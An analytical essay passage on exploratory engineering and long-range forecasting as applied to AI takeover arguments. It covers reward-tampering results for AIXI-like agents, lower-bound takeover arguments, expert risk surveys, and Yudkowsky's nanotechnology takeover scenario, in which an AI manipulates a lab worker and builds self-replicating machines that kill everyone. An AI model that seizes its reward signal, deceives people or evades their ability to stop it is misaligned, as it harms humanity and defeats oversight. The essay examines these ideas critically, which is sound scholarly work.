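Szabo calls projections of more than fifty years "at best complete nonsense" if they ignore what exploratory engineers have shown to be possible. This is too strong, since a feasible technology may well take longer than fifty years to arrive. But anyone who leaves such technology out of a projection is also assuming something about when it will arrive, usually without saying so.

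### Applying the method to AI

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed studying future AI systems in the same spirit. They were dissatisfied with the two main tools of AI safety engineering at the time, testing and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification). They write that both tools "lack foresight" because engineers can apply them only to particular systems that exist. This is slightly unfair to formal methods, which can prove things about a program before anyone runs it. But engineers still have to specify the program first, and they can't do that for the AI of 2050.

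Muehlhauser and Hibbard give several examples of people working out the theory of a technology before anyone built it. Scientists worked out the implications of physics for spaceflight decades before Sputnik. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before engineers built them. Since the 1980s, researchers have found algorithms and error-correction methods for quantum computers that nobody could yet build.

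For AI, Muehlhauser and Hibbard use a mathematical model called AIXI, devised by computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI is an agent that considers every computable way the universe might be. It gives simpler possibilities more weight, so, roughly speaking, a universe whose shortest description is *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It revises the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run the full version, so they rely on variants that need only finite computation.

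In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several types of such agents would seize control of their own inputs and feed themselves reward, much as rats in the 1950s kept pressing a lever that stimulated the reward circuits in their brains and neglected to eat. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with something more reliable. As remedies, Hibbard proposed defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world, so that it gains nothing by tampering with its reward signal, and Dewey proposed agents that learn human preferences from evidence.

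This work is useful, but its logic differs from Tsiolkovsky's. He needed one design that would succeed, while Ring and Orseau make a claim about every agent of a certain type, which is closer to what Turing did. If real systems turn out to be of another type, the claim won't apply to them, and an engineer's safety margin can't fix that. Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that AIXI may not lead to human-level AI. The theorems don't settle whether a language model trained with rewards will end up pursuing reward for its own sake.

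### Designs without a route

Critics of exploratory engineering say that a consistent design without a route to building it is no evidence that anyone can build it. They have a point, because physics allows many arrangements of atoms that no process may ever be able to assemble. For example, if only another copy of a device could make that device, calculating how well it would run won't help anyone make the first one.

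According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler's first book defined the possible as what people could make with manufacturing systems that could themselves be made with earlier systems, and so on back to the systems of today. A technology therefore counts as possible only if every step from today's systems to it would work.

Defenders answer that there are many possible routes to a technology and only one has to succeed. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, even though each route will probably fail. But if all ten routes end in the same difficult step, and that step has a 30 percent chance of being possible, the total falls to about 27 percent. Adding another hundred routes would raise it only to about 30 percent.

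The defenders are right when the routes really differ and people can test the early steps and improve on them. Fourmilab compares the situation to the early days of computer chips, when it was clear that a chip with a billion transistors would work if anyone could make it. Engineers got there because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next. The critics are right if every route depends on one step that nobody knows how to take, or if the "many routes" are only a list of research fields.

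### Arguing from a lower bound

Someone can cite an unbuilt technology in an argument about AI takeover without predicting that an AI would use it. They may only want to show that the AI could do at least that much. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) likewise describes Drexler's method as a way to find the lower bounds of what future technology can do.

1. There is a technology, *T*, that a superintelligence could develop.
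2. A superintelligence with *T* could take over.
3. Therefore, a superintelligence could take over, whether with *T* or with something it likes better.

The first premise is what logicians call an existential statement, a claim that at least one thing of a certain kind exists. Drexler contrasts such statements, which a single working example is enough to prove, with the laws of physics, which apply to every case and can be refuted by one counterexample.

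Chess offers a comparison. A club player who spots a forced checkmate in five moves can be sure that a grandmaster in the same position could win at least as quickly, perhaps with a checkmate in three that the club player would never find. But if the club player has overlooked a defence, that conclusion no longer follows. The grandmaster might still have a winning move, but the club player has given no reason to believe it.

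The same goes for *T*. If *T* turns out to be impossible, the argument survives only if something equally powerful is possible. The relevant probabilities come in a fixed order:

P(the AI uses *T*) ≤ P(the AI could develop *T*) ≤ P(the AI could develop *T* or something as powerful).

The complaint that nanotechnology is a "burdensome detail" applies to the probability that a specific technology *T* will be built. It doesn't apply to a lower-bound argument, which needs only the probability that something at least as powerful as *T* will be built. That probability is never smaller and may be much larger. But the engineering calculations are about *T*, so a defender who retreats to "something as powerful" may be right but can no longer cite those calculations as support.

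Even if a device would work, an AI might not be able to obtain it. The first premise requires an AI to develop the device from its actual starting point, with whatever laboratories it can use, before people notice and stop it. Generous margins for heat and strength support only the claim that the finished device would work. The second premise has a similar weakness, because an AI that takes thirty years to develop *T* may find that its opponents have *T* as well. The argument therefore needs a lower bound on what the AI could do in its circumstances, and exploratory engineering supplies only part of that bound.

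Sceptics who claim that a superintelligence could *not* take over would have to rule out every technology it might develop, including those nobody has thought of. The weaker claim that nobody has shown it could is much easier to defend.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Nuclear energy is the historical case that people cite most often in this debate. On 11 September 1933, according to Today in Science History, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. By his own account, he was thinking it over on a walk when he saw how atoms might yield power. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. The traditional date for this idea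 is 12 September, the day after the speech, though historians dispute it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the story in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) against people who are confident that superintelligence is far away. Rodney Brooks had said that worries about malevolent AI were premature by centuries, and Russell replied that the crucial insight can come within hours of an expert's dismissal.

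But Szilard's insight was a long way from a working technology. On the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that most of the resulting patent, which Szilard first filed in June 1934, describes a device that wouldn't work. In its main example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and releases a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs that neutron and releases another bound pair. Each reaction leads to only one more, so the process never grows. If each neutron released two others, there would be about a trillion trillion of them after 80 steps. Szilard did suggest that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but Wellerstein calculates that this reaction uses up energy instead of releasing it.

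Szilard's idea needed an element that behaved as he hoped, and in 1934 he had no evidence that one existed. Chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium, only in late 1938, and the first self-sustaining reaction followed on 2 December 1942. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* says that Szilard's concept "worked the first time it was tried", which makes it sound as if the 1933 idea only had to be built. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to ignore Szilard before fission was discovered, though one reader objected that Rutherford himself had proposed double neutrons in 1920. Wellerstein does credit Szilard with having already thought through what fission would mean when the news came.

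By Drexler's rules, Szilard was not doing exploratory engineering, because his plan needed a discovery that nobody had made. Tsiolkovsky's rocket is much better evidence for the method. The nuclear case is evidence that an important technology can arrive within a decade even when the science of the day gives no sound design for it.

Rutherford was also less wrong than people usually suppose. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that he was talking about bombarding atoms with protons from an accelerator, which was a hopeless way to produce power. In one surviving version of the remark, he limited it to present means and present knowledge. He was therefore applying something like the existing-capabilities restriction, and within it he was right. His listeners would have gone wrong only if they had taken a statement about the tools of 1933 as a forecast. The historian John Jenkin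 argues that Rutherford saw the possibility of a terrible weapon and played it down on purpose. If so, his public statement was a poor guide to what he believed.

In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a later episode in which Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted to know how seriously Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, took the danger of a chain reaction. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant that the possibility was remote, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that someone can occasionally see a drastic change coming before everyone else, and that even a great expert's first reaction is a poor guide. They do not conclude that every remote danger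 deserves attention.

Both points are fair, but the conversation took place in 1939, after the discovery of fission. The remaining question was whether splitting uranium released spare neutrons, and Szilard was able to test that within weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares also remark that people can always find plausible arguments against true claims, but people can find plausible arguments for false ones just as easily, so the remark doesn't help much in deciding which dismissed idea to believe.

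A single dismissed idea that soon succeeds is enough to refute the claim that technologies experts dismiss are always centuries away, but it doesn't show how often experts are wrong. Suppose physicists dismiss a thousand ideas and ten of them succeed within a decade. Historians will write about the ten. They would write the same ten stories if physicists had dismissed only twenty ideas, even though half of the dismissals would then have been mistakes instead of 1 percent. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's examples have the same problem, because they include no analyses that came to nothing. To find out how common such successes are, somebody has to collect predictions before anyone knows how they turned out, and then count how many came true.

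## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

A forecast about a technology can state that it is possible, that people will build it, or when they will build it. Records of forecast accuracy mostly cover the dates, and someone can be very bad at predicting dates but still be right about what is possible. Tsiolkovsky's claim that a rocket could reach orbit, for example, would have been right whether the first orbital launch came in 1957 or 2057. A prediction that people will build some machine one day can be confirmed but never refuted, because there is always more time.

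Nobody can yet check a hundred-year forecast about AI, unless the event it predicts has already happened. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, so even a forecast made that year would run until 2055. Until then, the evidence comes from shorter-range forecasts about AI and long-range forecasts about other subjects.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

The best evidence would be a large collection of old forecasts, each with a date, a probability and a known outcome. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few studies but could learn little from them.

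Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Anyone scoring these predictions has to decide how accurate weather forecasts must be to count as reliable, and whether a chess computer is a high-IQ machine.

Other forecasts were precise. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, 55 percent more than in 1975. It was actually about 6.1 billion, an increase of 50 percent. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the true figure was about 370. Both quantities were already rising steadily, so anyone could have come fairly close by extending the trend. Muehlhauser complains that old studies rarely compare forecasts with a simple method like this,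 so it is hard to tell whether the forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy. The studies rarely include probabilities either, so if a forecaster was right half the time, it is hard to tell whether she had claimed to be 50 percent sure, and so judged her own accuracy well, or had been overconfident and claimed 90 percent.

One of the studies Muehlhauser found, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, concluded that long-term technology forecasts succeed less often than random guesses. He finds its model of a random guess unconvincing. It is hard to say what a random guess would be for another 1964 forecast, "general immunization" by 2000. Muehlhauser paid the same researchers for a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but it had several of the same problems.

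At least one set of technology forecasts covering a whole generation has been scored. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list once that period had ended, and *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) discusses the exercise. The panel found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, though about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

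If fewer than half of your "very likely" predictions came true, you were too confident. Albright attributed the good result for computing to long, steady trends, as components kept getting cheaper and more powerful. That is encouraging for forecasts of computer hardware, but less so for AI, because no one can tell from the price of a chip what programmers will learn to do with it. The panel also had to interpret some fairly loose wording, and it already knew how history had turned out.

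Muehlhauser suggests elsewhere that what machines will do is easier to forecast than how they will do it, because people pay for the result. Someone in 1967 could have expected cheap calls across the Atlantic without knowing whether satellites or glass fibres would carry them. If he is right, that is another reason not to specify the device in a takeover scenario.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

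The psychologist Philip Tetlock is best known for testing political experts' forecasts of up to five years, which were often little more accurate than assuming past frequencies would continue. He also asked a few of the experts for longer-range forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored those forecasts after 2022 had passed.

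In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries would openly declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for 21 countries and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers picked things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

The main measure was the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. For comparison, the table also includes a hypothetical forecaster who knew in advance what share of all the events would happen and gave that share as the probability of every event.

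| | Specialists | Non-specialists | Same number every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Forecasts that reach 25 years ahead can be informative. Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting borders. Errors grew with time about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

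The nuclear result rests on very few events, though. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and two of them count twice because both groups judged them. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts against alternative histories. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They list the small samples and rushed forecasters among the study's faults, and call it surprising that they found anything worth writing up.

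The result is also hard to apply to future technology. Nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, so the forecasters only had to judge which governments would want them and manage to get them, not whether anyone could build something new.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years, a question that may stay open until 2097. To answer it well, a forecaster has to add up risk over time. If the chance of an event is *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

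1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century. People tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and some give nearly the same estimate for 25 years as for five. People answering surveys about AI may make the same mistake.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with a good record on questions that resolve within about two years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and that neither changed the other's views much. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability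 of extinction from AI by 2100 stayed about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and that half the experts dropped out. The experts' higher meetup attendance fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people worried about existential risks are more drawn to forecasting them.

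By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
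| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results reflect one surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected in 2022. If they count as a single observation, the evidence favours the experts by between two and four to one. If they were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities together would put the ratio at about 65 to 1.

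The rest of the results give little reason to think the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than both groups had predicted. Moving all their predicted dates earlier would therefore have made the AI forecasts more accurate and the climate technology forecasts less accurate.

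The error counts against the dates these people gave for more advanced AI. A forecaster who underestimated progress over the next three years has probably also underestimated it over the next ten. The error matters less for their forecasts of extinction, because extinction also depends on the AI's goals and on whether people could stop it. But the superforecasters did think speed was important, since they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 on the assumption that AGI, or AI with a comparable effect on the world, would arrive by 2070.

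The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer panel's separate estimates for slow and fast progress. In May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Neither is an estimate of takeover, but the gap suggests that a forecast for 2100 depends a lot on what happens before 2030.

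The same may be true of the disagreement between the two camps. In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with sharply different views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. By their own estimates, the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

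The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The worried group put the chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. That question also covered large falls in population and very low well-being, so the broader definition may explain some of the agreement. Still, many of the sceptics seem to have disagreed more about when AI would cause severe harm than about whether it would.

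The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the domain experts at 9 percent. The 2030 results will be a useful test of forecasts made eight years ahead, but no one can score the forecasts for 2100 until 70 years later.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments, but most respondents answer in a few minutes. For an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The median estimate was a 50 percent chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

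AI Impacts has since run a series of larger surveys, led by Katja Grace. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them responded. It randomly assigned them different versions of its question about extinction, which makes it possible to measure how much the wording affected their answers.

The basic version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Another version added "within the next 100 years". Its median was also 5 percent, and its mean was 14.4 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A third version asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, which is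 close to takeover in the sense used here, and its median was 10 percent.

The last result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways that AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and can't be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size ought not to differ in that direction. The specific wording may have made people think of a danger that the general wording did not.

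The researchers gave the same median, 5 percent, for the next century as for all time. If the risk were the same in every century, a 5 percent chance in one century would grow to about 40 percent over ten. They may think, reasonably, that humanity will either lose control in the next hundred years or be safe from then on. Or they may have paid little attention to the period, as Tetlock and colleagues would expect. Either way, we can learn little from the survey about the difference between a 100-year horizon and a 200-year one.

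Forecast dates depended even more on wording. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the two dates ought to be close together. AI Impacts reports that the date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in its survey fourteen months before, and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. The later survey covered more publication venues, which may explain part of the change. Even so, an estimate that can shift this much in fourteen months is a poor basis for deciding whether a technology is 100 or 200 years away.

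Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way encourages high answers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to the related suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5 percent. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the result, but it doesn't show how the same people would have answered a different question.

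One experiment suggests that changing only how a question is asked can greatly change the forecast. The persuasion tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, they gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller.

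Grace points out that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. People with practice in using probabilities probably wouldn't shift so far. The follow-up also changed both the format and the examples at the same time. One reader suggested separating their effects by pairing percentages with very rare events and odds with everyday ones, such as rolling a five on a die.

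O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and believe theirs is the largest such survey. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Researchers seldom answered extinction, as the title of Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* implies.

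These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. The London survey had a response rate of only 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for AI Impacts, and took place in the summer of 2024, when models that reason at length before answering had not yet been released.

In the newest survey of researchers, from November 2026, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). People could share this policy preference while disagreeing widely about how likely a takeover is or when it might come.

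Other groups give quite different answers to much the same question. At a public event at Harvard about AI risk, the audience's median estimate before the talks was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about AI risk, so their figure is better read as a summary of the human debate than as an independent estimate.

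### Why the estimates differ so widely

In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal tries to explain such a spread.

Part of the explanation is that a probability has no natural lower limit. If you guess the population of Tanzania, you know it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion. But a guess about the probability of extinction can be wrong by a factor of a million without looking absurd. People therefore stay close to the first number they heard, and if it came from a respected thinker, a whole community may end up with estimates near it.

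Modesty can also mislead people. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked whether the one under Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he puts the chance at 5 percent, while the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Splitting the question into steps doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50 percent chance at each. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances in the later ones should go up. Carlsmith's six premises avoid this mistake because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Someone estimating these probabilities can still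 fail to imagine how different the world would look by the fifth step.

The most important of titotal's reasons for long-horizon arguments is that good data can be about the wrong thing. Researchers have compiled data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the number of deaths follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by about the same factor. Extending this pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of one in the next 50 years.

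titotal advises against taking that number seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten, and the extension covers another seven. If each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by 10^*b*, seven of them divide it by 10^(7*b*). Over the period, the measured slope varied by as much as 1.5, and a change of 1.5 in *b* changes the final answer by a factor of 10^10.5, or about 30 billion.

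Extrapolation is even harder for AI, since too few people have died because of AI for anyone to fit a reliable trend line. An estimate made this way would probably be tiny, and it would describe today's AI, which is not what people fear. titotal adds that nobody knows where the technology will be in a few decades or how society will respond to it.

He or she concludes that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse than to inform. That seems right for an exact percentage by 2100. But the reasons on the list explain why the estimates vary, and they don't show whether the high or the low ones are wrong. The man with the volcano overestimates the risk, while people who assume that tomorrow will resemble today underestimate it. If data about present AI can't support an estimate of 10 percent for the risk from AI in 2100, they can't support an estimate of one in a million either.

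## Molecular nanotechnology as a test case

Molecular nanotechnology is the best documented of the unbuilt technologies that appear in arguments about AI takeover. Drexler described it in the 1980s, so people have had forty years to check his calculations, try the first experiments and compare the predicted dates with what happened.

### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would use a process called mechanosynthesis, holding reactive molecules and pressing them together at chosen points so that each bond forms where the designer wants it. By repeating this many times, a machine could build a product with nearly every atom in its planned place.

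In 1981, Drexler suggested a route that began with designed proteins, because cells already use proteins to position molecules while they react, according to Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026). His book *Engines of Creation* made the idea famous in 1986, and the more technical *Nanosystems* followed in 1992. The mature version is a factory, perhaps small enough for a desktop, full of tiny conveyor belts, gears and arms made of diamond or something similarly stiff. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* describes billions of these arms assembling a piece of beef indistinguishable from a cow's.

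GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) reports Drexler's calculations that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second and that a factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single device placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 trillion years. To finish in 10,000 seconds, the factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once.

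Nobody could make that many devices one by one, so the machines have to make more machines. Drexler calculated that a production system could double its own equipment in less than 10,000 seconds. If a machine with the mass of a bacterium, about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, could copy itself at that pace, and the copies did the same, there would be a kilogram of them after 50 doublings. This would take less than six days if they never ran short of energy or materials. Growth like this is the main reason nanotechnology appears in takeover scenarios.

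People often confuse several inventions in molecular nanotechnology. Ventura explains that a molecular machine only needs moving parts, an assembler guides chemical reactions, a factory coordinates many assemblers, and a self-replicator makes a working copy of itself. Someone can build a molecular motor without getting much closer to a self-replicator. Drexler told GiveWell that he was less certain of his 1986 analysis of small mobile assemblers than of his later analysis of factories. He also said that the factories could not make every possible object.

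### Yudkowsky's lower bound

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In his example, an AI orders proteins from a commercial laboratory and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix them. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds better machinery. That machinery eventually produces "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, and then kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky picks nanotechnology because people have analysed in detail what "definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds" on what it could do.

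That analysis doesn't cover everything the example requires. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a factory that takes in simple molecules such as natural gas or acetylene, runs on mains electricity, needs cooling, and probably does its chemistry in a vacuum. Machines that live in the open air would have to collect their own carbon, generate their own power, and keep water and oxygen away from their chemistry. Even if every calculation about the factory is right, that doesn't show that a machine the size of a bacterium could do all this.

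Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict their shapes. The example is a fair point against people who are too sure of what AI can't do. But AlphaFold learned from a large archive of protein structures that scientists had measured, and there is no such archive for diamond machine parts.

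### The attempt to build with diamond

titotal, who is a computational physicist, looked into the science behind the scenario in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" turned out to be Yudkowsky's own, and its earliest appearance online seems to be a 2021 tweet. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the smallest of which is adamantane. Advocates of nanofactories use it for almost any very stiff solid, including sapphire.

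People had done real research on building with diamond, though. Two theorists, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, informally started the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000, and by 2010 it had 25 participants in four countries. They planned to show that a tool could place carbon atoms on diamond, then build complex structures under computer control, then run huge numbers of tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could make another factory.

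The hardest part of placing an atom is releasing it. A tool small enough to place single atoms can't grip them, so it has to form a chemical bond with each atom and later break that bond. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and then ripping your hand away.

In one paper, the collaboration simulated a tool made of diamondoid cages, in which two germanium atoms held a pair of carbon atoms. The pair bonded readily to the diamond surface. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single chemical bonds), which a machine could supply. But the carbon tended to come away with the tool, because that left the system at lower energy. The germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind in four of five runs, and a silicon version failed every time. The simulations also suggested that two tools would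 stick together if they met.

A later paper disputed this, reporting that the germanium tool successfully left the carbon behind every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found that hard to believe but did not feel able to judge it. The earlier five runs were weak evidence, since a tool that worked half the time would do that badly in almost 20% of sets of five. The opposite results from two simulations of the same tool are more worrying, because only an experiment could show which was right.

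Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised the idea in a public debate in 2004, led the collaboration's one experimental team. His team started work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few blurry images of its surface. Without sharp images, nobody can tell whether a tool has placed anything. The microscope's tip caused much of the trouble. Researchers can repair a damaged tip on silicon with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface, but on diamond they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch that the tip could flip.

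As far as titotal could tell, the collaboration ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond. The collaboration estimated that its members contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, when it wanted $1 million to $5 million.

### Predictions and outcomes

In a 1991 book, Drexler and two co-authors asked when molecular nanotechnology would arrive and answered, "No one knows." But Drexler and others also gave dates. In 1993 he predicted "remarkable results around 2015" in Wired magazine, including a million supercomputers that would fit in a pocket, according to Elon University's record of the prediction. The table also includes the dates that titotal collected and an estimate that Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, gave GiveWell.

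| Who and when | What they expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1993 | Devices of molecular size, and a million supercomputers in a pocket, around 2015 | Wrong; a good phone in 2015 could match perhaps a few supercomputers of 1993 |
| Drexler, 1995, as Yudkowsky reported it | Molecular nanotechnology in about 2015 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology by 2010 | Wrong |
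| Nanofactory Collaboration, 2000s | The first three stages of its plan by 2023 | Wrong |
| Nanofactory Collaboration, 2000s | Commercial nanofactories by 2030 | No prototype |
| Drexler and Phoenix, 2015 | Possibly within a decade, given enough money and agreement on a route | It did not arrive, and neither did the agreement |
| titotal, 2023 | At least 60 years at the current rate of research, if ever | Open until 2083 |

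Every optimistic date for molecular nanotechnology that has passed was too early. Some of the forecasters assumed funding that never came, but predicting when a technology will arrive includes predicting whether anyone will pay for the research. Forecasters in the persuasion tournament were also too optimistic about carbon capture, though not about AI.

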